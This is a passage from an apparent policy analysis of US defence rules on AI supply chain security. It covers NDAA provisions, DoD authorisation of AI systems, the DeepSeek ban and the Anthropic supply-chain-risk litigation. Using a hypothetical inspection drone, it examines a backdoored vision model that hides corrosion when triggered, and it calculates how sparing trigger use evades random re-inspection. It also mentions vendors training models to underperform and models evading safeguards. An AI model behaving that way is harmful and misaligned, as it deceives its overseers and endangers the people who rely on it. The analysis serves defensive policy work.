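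The word "acquired", which Congress did not define, could also cause trouble. If the Air Force bought finished inspections as a service and the contractor kept the drone and the model, it is debatable whether the Pentagon would have acquired an AI system.

Once the drone is delivered, much of the responsibility passes to the Air Force. In a companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for its own AI systems throughout their life cycle. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, supply chain attacks and harmful code hidden in saved model files. The two sections could cover the drone before and after delivery, provided that the policy and the framework are compatible.

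### Why supporters want the whole life cycle

The eight-agency guidance on AI, first published two months before the act became law, treats data, models, software, hardware and outside services as one supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued it with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea. They advise organisations to identify suppliers and subcontractors, put security requirements into contracts and consider asking for the right to audit. They also recommend an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components and their origins.

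One of the agencies' technical points supports treating the publisher's work on a file as part of the supply chain. A contractor can confirm that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the publisher posted. The agencies point out that a matching checksum doesn't show whether the file was changed before publication. To find that out, the contractor has to look at how the publisher made the file.

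The agencies offered their guidance as advice and left each organisation to decide which measures to put first. It is therefore good support for considering every part of the supply chain, but weaker support for a contract that imposes duties on every part.

The Coalition for Secure AI argues that a weakness at any stage can spread through the whole system. It found that industry frameworks from Google, Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE focus on deployed models and do not cover earlier stages enough. It also counts evaluation tools as part of the supply chain. If nobody can reproduce a test, an attacker can use fraudulent results to get a malicious model approved. This helps explain why evaluation software belongs on Congress's list.

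But the coalition also acknowledges that, with so many organisations involved, it is hard to tell who is responsible when something fails. Even with a broad definition of covered technology, the Pentagon would have to assign each duty to someone able to carry it out.

Defence companies attach conditions to their support. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), based on a presentation by the security chief of the large contractor Leidos, calls for an AI certification scheme modelled on CMMC. The trade association wants the government to phase the scheme in, so that contractors do not face a "compliance cliff", and to measure from the start whether it reduces risk. Its board questioned whether CMMC had ever been shown to improve security. The association also asked the government to clarify how contractors should classify and handle trained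 weights and fine-tuning data. Its members might benefit from certification, since large contractors can absorb the cost more easily than small rivals. But the request to measure results is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because poor results would count against the scheme.

### Trade secrets, delay and small suppliers

Companies may fear that the framework would expose their trade secrets, since it covers details of methods and algorithms. Section 1513 requires them to protect those details, not hand them over, but an assessor may need to see training code or data records to check that they are secure. Civilian contractors face the problem more directly. Password Protected's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) describes a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, that would govern both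 disclosure and data rights.

Congress has partly answered this objection by saying that requirements must be "narrowly tailored", as far as practicable, to the particular technology and to the tasks each company performs. A company that only stores encrypted weights, for example, should not have to explain how they were trained. But tailoring gives the developer little protection, because the assessor has to check the developer's methods. Section 1513 contains no rule on what an assessor may copy, keep or share. The Pentagon could add one, but until it does, the objection remains strong.

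Congress addressed delay more directly, requiring the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. The Pentagon must also, where feasible, allow for "trade space analysis", which compares what different combinations of requirements cost and achieve. Suppose, using invented figures, that isolating the drone's training network costs $300,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a tampered model reaching the fleet from 5% to 4%, while retesting every compressed model costs $60,000 and lowers that chance from 5% to 3%. Isolation costs $300,000 for each percentage point and retesting costs $30,000, so a sensible buyer would start with retesting.

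The method is sound, but it depends on numbers that are hard to get. RAND's experts were very uncertain about how well many AI-specific measures work, and the Internet Security Alliance had doubts even about CMMC, which is much older. Without better evidence, officials could use the same analysis to justify either a strict rule or a weak one.

The Pentagon's leadership is aware of the burden. In March testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program*, Davies (2026) complained that the chief information officer's own office was "focused on cybersecurity compliance as an output". Davies wanted lower barriers for companies new to defence work and a more secure supply chain. A life-cycle framework would help secure the supply chain but could easily raise the barriers for new companies.

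The text gives small suppliers the least protection. Narrow tailoring should spare them duties unrelated to their work, but Congress included no exemption or financial help for them. The required cost comparison covers costs to the Pentagon and harm to the country's security and technological leadership. A small supplier's own expenses count only indirectly, for example if they raise prices or drive the firm out of defence work. The Internet Security Alliance warns that small firms already struggle to afford AI-based defences against state-sponsored attackers.

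By contrast, Section 866 of the same act required the Pentagon to harmonise its cybersecurity rules for contractors and reduce those specific to individual contracts by 1 June 2026, according to *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, the law firm Akin's account of the bill before it passed. One common AI standard could be consistent with that requirement, but a separate set of AI rules for each programme would not be.

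Narrow tailoring and cost weighing are good answers to the objection that Congress imposed the same heavy burden on everyone. They do not fully address concerns about trade secrets or small suppliers, where the outcome depends almost entirely on rules the Pentagon has yet to publish.

### Where the framework stands

Congress set no deadline for the framework. It asked for a progress update within 180 days, which Crowell & Moring calculates as 16 June 2026 in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The department-wide policy under Section 1512 was due at the same time, and a report on the Pentagon's existing AI security practices was due by 31 August. The law firm also notes that CMMC grew out of a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to come into effect.

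As of early December 2026, neither the update nor the review appears to be public, and there is no sign of a draft framework or contract clause, so contractors have no public text to work from. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, noted that the June deadline had passed and asked what the framework would do. The Pentagon may have met its deadlines privately, since both reports go to congressional committees and neither section requires publication.

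Open disagreement does not seem to explain the silence, since Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes AI cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree. But Davies mentioned neither section in the March testimony, and the suspension of its next phase has unsettled CMMC, the scheme the framework is supposed to extend.

Civilian procurement has moved faster. The General Services Administration published its draft AI clause in February 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that by 1 October the agency had issued an AI policy that contracting officers could use immediately, before formal rulemaking. Congress is considering further duties. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.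 A House Armed Services Committee text for the next defence act would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

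## The view that the deployed system should be authorised and the model assessed as a component

The Pentagon has published no life-cycle framework, but its officials still have to decide which AI systems may run, and they do so one deployed system at a time. On this view, the model is a component inside a security boundary that also contains the computers, networks and software that run the model. An official authorises the whole system, using an assessment of the model as part of the evidence.

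The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), from the office of the Department of Defense's chief information officer, sets out the approach most fully. The version discussed here is the second, dated 14 July 2025.

### The host and the model

Section 4.1 of the guide divides an AI system into two layers. The infrastructure layer is the hosting environment, which supplies the model with computing power, storage, network connections and security monitoring. It has an authorisation boundary and needs an authorisation to operate (ATO). If it exchanges data with a system outside that boundary, a written agreement must describe the connection and the authority for it. The agreement also helps network defenders avoid mistaking the AI system's activity for an attack.

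The rule for the other layer, the model, is that "AI models do not need an ATO." A model instead goes through Assess Only, the Pentagon's process for technology below the level of a complete system, such as an application or a radio. The cybersecurity team works out which security requirements apply to the model, adapts them to its intended use and checks whether the model meets them. Nobody formally accepts the model's risk separately. The results go into the host's authorisation package, the evidence the authorising official uses to make a decision. An assessor reviews the combined package before it reaches the official.

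Assess Only is lighter than a full authorisation but can still cover a lot. The main change in version 2 was a list of security controls to consider when assessing a model, including documenting its provenance, confirming that it is genuine and unaltered, and checking its integrity. A model assessment could therefore include checks for tampering that a CMMC Level 2 assessor would have no duty to make, but each team chooses which of the listed controls to apply.

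Adding a model to an authorised host will usually not require a new authorisation. The authorising official has the final say, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new decision.

### What is advice and what is binding

The Department of Defense describes the guide's contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices", and Pentagon organisations may meet their obligations in other ways. Those obligations come from the rules the guide cites, chiefly DoD Instruction 8510.01. Under that instruction, every Pentagon system needs a valid authorisation before it starts operating, and a system is not exempt because one of its components is called a model.

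These rules bind the Pentagon's own organisations. They usually apply to a contractor through its contract, which may be vague. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a 2021 review of five weapon programmes by Congress's auditor. Three of the programmes had awarded contracts without setting out the cybersecurity process requirements, and some contracts only required the company to comply with the Pentagon's risk framework. A contractor with such a contract may learn what evidence the official wants only after it has built the system.

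A newer instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September and is also binding. It requires Pentagon organisations to authorise, monitor and protect the automated pipelines that build and deliver their software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and include that record in the evidence package. This requirement would cover an AI coding assistant that helped write the drone's flight program, but it is less clear that it covers the drone's vision model, which neither writes nor tests software.

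The guide follows the Risk Management Framework, a sequence of steps that ends in authorisation and continued monitoring. According to Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (2025), a new construct replaces that framework and may lead the Pentagon to ask contractors for real-time monitoring data. The Department of Defense's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, keeps the old steps but groups them into five phases, with assessment under "Test" and authorisation under "Onboard". Authorising the host system and assessing the model inside it would fit either scheme.

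### Where the evidence goes in each setting

The host's approval differs across the five settings the guide covers, but in each one the model goes through Assess Only and its evidence goes into another party's authorisation package.

| Setting | How the host gains approval | Package that receives the model's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On-premises server | The full authorisation process | The server's |
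| Cloud | Authorisation under the Pentagon's cloud security requirements | The cloud host's |
| Hybrid cloud | An authorisation for the combined environment, often with a further approval to connect to a public cloud | The combined environment's |
| Weapon system, including autonomous vehicles | The full process, with added requirements for control systems and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | The weapon system's |
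| Edge device | Its own authorisation, or Assess Only as part of a larger system | The device's, or the larger system's |

An on-premises server is the simplest case. Its owner works out how sensitive the information is, then selects security controls and puts them in place. Meanwhile, the model's team prepares its own evidence. An assessor reviews the evidence for both the server and the model before the official decides whether to authorise the system.

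A cloud provider runs much of the host, so approval comes in two stages. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages many of the Pentagon's shared networks, issues a provisional authorisation for the provider's service. A mission's authorising official can then rely on DISA's work when authorising that mission's use of the service. Evidence about the model is considered at this second stage, because DISA approves the service without regard to any one model.

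The Pentagon's impact levels, which rank cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold, determine what the provider has to show. Impact Level 2 is for public information, and a provider with a FedRAMP authorisation qualifies through reciprocity, where one organisation accepts another's assessment. Impact Level 4 covers non-public information, including CUI, and adds Pentagon-specific controls known as FedRAMP+. Level 5 also covers CUI, but for national security systems, and is more demanding and expensive. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Carroll points out that the line between Levels 4 and 5 is open to interpretation, since some guidance lets commanders designate their own systems as national security systems, and they tend to regard those systems as critical.

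A hybrid cloud combines environments, such as a base's own servers and a commercial service. The authorising official has to assemble a package for the whole arrangement. If it includes a public cloud, the organisation that needs the system will probably also have to request an "Enterprise to Public" authorisation. Evidence about the model goes into the package for the whole hybrid cloud, whichever part the model runs on.

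Evidence about the model is handled the same way for a weapon system as for a server, except that the host includes the machinery the software controls. If an edge device has its own authorisation, the model's evidence goes into the device's package. If the Pentagon has assessed the device only as a component, the assessments of both the device and the model go into the larger system's package.

### The inspection drone's package

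Suppose the Air Force will own the finished inspection system, which runs the model on the drone and stores the photographs and logs in a commercial cloud. The unit must first find an authorising official. Carroll notes that the Air Force has had more than two dozen, each responsible for a field such as aircraft or logistics. An inspection drone could fall under either.

The damage photographs are CUI, so the cloud service needs at least Impact Level 4, or Level 5 if someone designates the system as a national security system. The drone is harder to classify. It is an edge device, but the guide lists autonomous vehicles under weapon systems, and a drone that plans its own route around a bomber might count as a weapon system even though it is unarmed. If so, it would also have to meet the control-system requirements.

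The contractor then assembles the evidence on the model. The Department of Defense asks for the model's acquisition source, training background, scan results and security test results, along with purchasing documents and records of changes. Where applicable, it also asks for a software bill of materials, which lists the packages inside a piece of software. The contractor can describe the fine-tuning well because its own engineers did it, but for the base model's training it may have only what the developer published. The change records should include the engineers' compression of the model, and the test results should come from the compressed version.

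If a scan finds a serious flaw in the host, administrators fix it and the model's team tests the model again in case the fix has affected it. If they can't fix the flaw before deployment, the official may refuse the authorisation or accept the remaining risk in writing, with a plan for removing it.

Nobody has defined how much evidence is enough, and the guide acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer to what cybersecurity criteria is sufficient". The evidence should support an official's "reasonable acceptance" of the remaining risk, so two reasonable officials could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough to let the drone fly. This gives programmes more reason to engage in "authorizing official shopping", an informal practice Carroll describes, in which they look for an official who has time for them and, sometimes, one with a reputation for asking for less.

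The resulting boundary includes the drone, the cloud service, the data stores, the logs and the software packages installed on them. The public repository and the base model's developer are outside it, although the authorisation package should describe them. If the contractor runs the update server, it is probably an outside system that needs a written connection agreement.

The training environment is a borderline case. The guide calls for an authorised environment for developing models, but it applies only to systems operated by or for the Pentagon. A contractor that fine-tunes a model on its own rented machines, as a step in making a product, could argue that the guide doesn't cover those machines. The DFARS clause would still require it to protect the photographs.

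### Why start with the place where the model runs

The best argument for this view is that the Air Force controls where the model runs, even if it knows little about how the developer made it. It can cut the model off from the internet, let it write to only one folder, and block every unapproved connection. It can do this for a model from any country, with or without the developer's help. But it cannot audit the whole history of a commercial model. The developer may refuse to open its records, and even a willing developer may not know where every training image came from.

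An authorised host can also serve many products. Carroll reports that the Pentagon's pre-approved software platforms can automatically satisfy more than 80% of the required controls for an application designed to run on them. Assessors can then concentrate on what is new, including the model.

The guide does not fully accept limits on what the buyer can demand. It says Pentagon organisations must hold their suppliers to the same security standards as the organisation using the AI system. Taken literally, this would bring back most of the life-cycle view, along with the problem of developers who have no contract.

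Speed is another reason to separate the model from the host. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) declared that "speed wins" and ordered its AI office to arrange with vendors to make the newest models available within 30 days of public release. The department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. The strategy also lists authorisations to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and calls for officials to accept one another's authorisations quickly.

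A separate authorisation for each model would almost certainly miss the 30-day target. Carroll found no reliable official figures on how long authorisations take, but cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects in which they took up to 36 months. The sample is small, and the firm's clients may have had unusually difficult cases, but even a few months would be too long. If the host is already authorised, only the model's assessment has to fit within the 30 days.

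Delays in authorisation also weaken security, because an unpatched system is exposed to attack. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while critical fixes awaited authorisation, though this is one person's account.

The Army is trying to approve ordinary software faster. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that opened in October, where vendors can submit code for automated security tests and get results in near-real time, even before the Army has asked for bids. An Army official said the aim was to make the process more accessible without lowering the requirements. The service could speed up approval of the drone's control software, but it tests only code, not model weights.

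The strategy could also undermine the approach it seems to favour. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Federal law obliges agencies to protect their information systems, but Assess Only is the Pentagon's own process, so the board could in principle waive parts of it. Using an already authorised host is a sensible way to save time only if someone still assesses the model.

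Congress has also strengthened the case by limiting what the Pentagon can demand of commercial suppliers. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a legal survey, sets out the changes. Under Section 1822, the Pentagon may not buy a non-commercial product until it has determined that no suitable commercial one is available. Under Section 1821, the DFARS must list the defence-specific clauses that may apply to commercial purchases, instead of listing those that do not.

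Section 1824 then bars the Pentagon from requiring any other clause in a commercial subcontract, unless an under secretary determines in writing that exempting the supplier would be against the department's interest. The limit applies only to subcontracts signed after the new lists appear in the DFARS.

The Pentagon may find it even harder to apply contract clauses to the contractor's cloud account. Congress does not count an agreement as a subcontract if it supplies goods or services for use across many contracts and cannot be tied to a particular one. A general cloud subscription fits that description well. The Pentagon may not require any clauses in such supply agreements without the same kind of written determination. Briefing Papers notes that Congress mistakenly refers to a definition of "other supply agreement" that does not exist.

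A clause implementing the life-cycle framework in Section 1513 would normally apply only to the prime contractor, but it could reach commercial subcontractors if the Pentagon put it on the list of clauses that apply to them. An authorising official, however, can restrict what a model may do on a government host without a clause in the developer's contract.

### A corrupted model on a sound host

The obvious objection is that a well-protected host can run a corrupted model, just as a contractor with a perfect SP 800-171 score can install one. The host's protections may even preserve the stencil backdoor by preventing changes to the file. The Department of Defense warns in the guide that poisoned training data can introduce weaknesses that "may not be easily detectable", and testing may not expose them.

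The division of labour adds to the problem. Authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. A backdoor that makes a model miss corrosion is a security failure that looks like poor performance, so the security team and the testers could each assume the other will catch it. Carroll argues that assessors rarely combine knowledge of the newest software, the threats to it, the mission and the authorisation process, and that the result is often "compliance theater". If so, extensive documentation of the model may give the official too much confidence.

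Supporters can reply that the host system limits the damage even if nobody spots the corruption. This argument works well when the model would have to do something unusual to cause harm. For example, a language model might read maintenance records and draft work orders. If it can read only those records, cannot reach the internet and needs a person to approve each order, a corrupted version will struggle to send files to an adversary or ground a squadron. Monitoring might also catch the attempt.

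The reply is much weaker for the inspection drone. Its model causes harm by leaving a corroded panel unmarked, and it should leave most panels unmarked. No restriction on permissions can prevent this harm without making the drone useless. Monitoring the host computer would not help much either, because it behaves normally throughout.

For the drone, then, the reply depends on someone checking the model's answers against the aircraft. Suppose mechanics re-inspect a random share r of the panels that the model reports as sound, and always recognise corrosion when they see it. If the backdoor has hidden corrosion on k panels, the chance that they find at least one is about

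1 − (1 − r)^k.

With a 5% sample and 20 corroded panels, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 64%. With three corroded panels, it falls to about 14%. An attacker who uses the trigger sparingly could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and mechanics who found a missed panel might think the miss was an ordinary error.

The check may also be skipped, because the guide lets an authorising official accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they document and justify the decision. The guide warns that attackers can flood a system with junk data to make monitoring more expensive. The Air Force would have its own reason to keep the sample small, since it is buying the drone to save mechanics from inspecting every panel by hand.

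## The view that what matters is who controls the supplier and can change the model

On the fourth view of the boundary, the people who made a model matter most, and an official can secure the computer that runs it and still know little about them. A component is a risk on this view if someone who may act against the United States owns its supplier, can change it after delivery or can switch it off. It is a risk even if it passes every test, because a supplier that behaves well today may send a different model next month.

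Who owns a supplier does not determine how much control the supplier has over the model. If the drone contractor downloads a Chinese company's public vision model and runs it on its own machines, the company cannot alter that copy. If the contractor sends its photographs to a model that an American company runs over the internet, that company can change the model at any time. Congress has legislated mainly about ownership, while the Pentagon's dispute with the American AI company Anthropic is mainly about control.

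### What Section 1532 excludes

Congress put an ownership rule in the same defence act as the Section 1513 life-cycle framework. The rule treats named companies differently from countries. Its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

The named companies are DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and its parent, High Flyer. The ban covers any AI that either company develops, as well as AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of this AI from Pentagon systems. By the same date, contractors had to stop using it in their work on Pentagon contracts.

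The rule about countries is weaker. It concerns AI companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, appear on either of two US government lists, or are under the unmitigated ownership, control or influence of one of those countries. Congress required the Secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance to exclude AI from such companies where it poses a risk to national security. Section 1532 itself lets a contractor use another Chinese developer's model unless such guidance covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* both describe a ban on AI from these countries without mentioning that it depends on the Secretary issuing guidance.

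It is also unclear how far down the supply chain the ban extends. King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says that it applies to subcontractors, but Congress wrote only "contractor" and did not tell prime contractors to copy the ban into their subcontracts. A cautious prime contractor would copy it anyway, because a subcontractor's work is part of performing the prime contract.

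The ban covers the tools contractors use as well as the products they deliver. An engineer who asks a DeepSeek chatbot to debug the drone's flight code breaks the rule, even if none of the chatbot's code ends up in the drone. The same engineer may use the chatbot for work on a civilian customer's crop-survey drone. Software that serves the whole company, such as a tool for scheduling staff, is harder to classify. Freshfields, another law firm, compares the ban with the 2019 ban on Huawei telecommunications equipment and notes that contractors will have to investigate the origins and ownership of the AI they use. The seller of a commercial product may not advertise that it contains a DeepSeek model.

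The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for national security testing and analysis, for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities, or for "mission critical functions". The last two grounds could cover much of what the Pentagon does. The Secretary must also take the steps that seem necessary to reduce the risks of a waiver. A contractor cannot grant itself an exception, even to test a DeepSeek model for backdoors on the Pentagon's behalf.

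### A model fine-tuned from an excluded one

Suppose the contractor's engineers fine-tune a DeepSeek vision model on the Air Force's photographs. Arguing that the result is their own model would not help them, because they had to run DeepSeek's model to fine-tune it, and they did so in performing a Pentagon contract.

The harder case is a model that another American firm fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights last year and now sells under its own name. The drone contractor has never handled the original. Whether the contractor may use the fine-tuned model depends on whether DeepSeek still counts as the developer, and Congress did not define "developed by".

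There are good arguments both for and against applying the ban to the derivative. The derivative starts from DeepSeek's weights, and a backdoor in them may survive fine-tuning. The ban would also be very easy to evade if a new name were enough to escape it. On the other hand, the American firm developed the product it sells. Congress extended the ban to "successor" AI only where DeepSeek or one of the High Flyer entities developed it, which suggests it meant later versions from the same companies. Congress also set a 20% threshold for High Flyer's stake in a company but none for how much of a model must come from DeepSeek.

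The case for exclusion is weaker if the American firm used distillation, which here means training a new model on the answers of DeepSeek's model. The new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, though it may reproduce some of its model's behaviour. Because Congress defined AI to include "techniques", a very literal reading of the ban could even cover a training method that DeepSeek published. That reading seems unlikely, since it could exclude American models built with the same method. The ban clearly applies if DeepSeek fine-tunes an American company's weights.

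A cautious contractor would treat any model with a DeepSeek ancestor as excluded, or ask the contracting officer for a written answer. Either way, it has to know the model's ancestry, which developers who use public models often fail to check.

The rule still has some use despite these gaps. A company name is much easier to check than a set of weights, and if nobody can reliably find a hidden backdoor, it is reasonable to avoid suppliers that a rival government could compel to plant one. But a name is also easy to fake, so the ban does nothing about a backdoored model that an attacker uploads under an American-sounding name. It also excludes a harmless DeepSeek file on an isolated computer.

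### How the Pentagon came to designate Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

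In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

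The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk covers "any person", not only an adversary. Companies must challenge an exclusion under this second law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. As a result, two courts heard the dispute at the same time.

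### What a vendor can change after delivery

The two sides disagreed about how much power Anthropic had over a model the Pentagon was already using. Any vendor's power over a model in use depends on how the customer receives it.

| After delivery, can the vendor... | Reached over the internet | Hosted in a government cloud | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the model? | Yes, at any time | Only if it has access; otherwise it can only offer a new version | Only by offering a new version |
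| block or filter requests? | Yes | Only through a filter that it controls | Only through a filter built in beforehand |
| read the user's prompts? | Usually, within the limits of the contract | Only if the customer allows it | No, unless the software reports back |
| switch the model off? | Yes | Only if it has access; the cloud company can | No, unless the software needs the vendor's permission to run |

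A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers. The vendor runs the computers, so it can swap the weights, rewrite the standing instructions or close the account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the court found no sign of malice. The incident still shows that a vendor's safety choices can accidentally interrupt lawful government work.

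The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a separate set of models hosted on partners' platforms. According to evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed copy or read the Pentagon's prompts. A limited monitor scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The weights stay fixed until someone installs a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test first. These facts may not hold for other models in government clouds, because another vendor could negotiate remote access.

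The customer gets the most independence when the supplier hands over the weights. The developer of the drone's open-weight base model has no power over the contractor's copy. Whoever holds the key that signs the drones' updates controls the fleet.

None of these arrangements removes the influence a vendor had during training. A vendor with no remote access could still have trained the model to perform badly at certain tasks, and it can put new behaviour into the next version.

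### The two sides and the two rulings

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could control Claude remotely. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Government lawyers later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access the model after deployment.

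They still had a stronger argument, about trust, that does not depend on remote access. Anthropic trains every version of Claude and understands its behaviour better than any customer. It had told the Pentagon that it considered some lawful military uses unacceptable. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that the company had suggested officials call it to ask for exceptions to its limits. If Anthropic's objections shaped the next model's training, ordinary tests might not reveal this, and a commander might learn of it only when the model failed. On this argument, the Pentagon need not wait for sabotage to stop relying on such a vendor. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor may criticise the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military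 uses creates serious operational uncertainty.

Anthropic's best reply is that openly refusing a contract term is very different from secretly sabotaging a system. Its limits were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and confirmed that it had no objection to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If the power to shape a model in training were enough to make a vendor a supply chain risk, almost every AI vendor would be one. Anthropic also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national defence days before the designation, and that Michael wrote the day after it that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

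On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252, that the designation was arbitrary, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech without giving it a fair chance to respond. It also found that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic exceeded what Congress had authorised. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor.

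The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that integrating Claude into its systems, whether by the department or its contractors, posed a risk covered by section 4713, while Judge Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the majority also found no constitutional violation. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion, reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

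Both rulings on the statutes can stand, because section 4713 is worded more broadly. The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggested a narrower set of threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

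On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it objects that the Secretary would have "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive, which is a thin basis for a forecast. Until the court acts, the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force.

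*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's estimate in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work to other vendors. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having several suppliers limits the damage if one withdraws, but it does not show whether any of them has tampered with a model. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* relays lawyers' advice that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

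### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the Pentagon to learn more about the people inside its AI vendors. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. Vincent reported in October that the Secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

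Companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training, how they protect them, and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged models or data. They would also have to report when a model evaded safeguards or took unrequested autonomous actions. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights. They would have seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying model behaviour, but that period would start only when they discovered that the issue was material, so a slow internal review could delay the report.

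The bill would fill a gap in the existing 72-hour rule for contractors, which covers incidents that affect certain government information. A vendor's weights may contain no such information. Access lists would also help the Pentagon judge whether an insider could alter a model before delivery, a risk that hosting the model in a government cloud does not remove. But a small drone contractor would fall far below the bill's threshold, and the developer of a free open-weight model might have no Pentagon contract.

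There is no sign that the bill has advanced since October. Senator Gillibrand's office had announced a broader bill in June with the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines. Banks described insider-threat reporting as part of the annual defence bill in an undated Fox interview, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Inclusion in that bill would give it a better chance of becoming law. In the House, Jackson (2026) offered a milder proposal in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, under which the Pentagon would issue non-binding guidance for contractors on insider threats.

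## Whether a compromised repository or training environment reaches the fielded system

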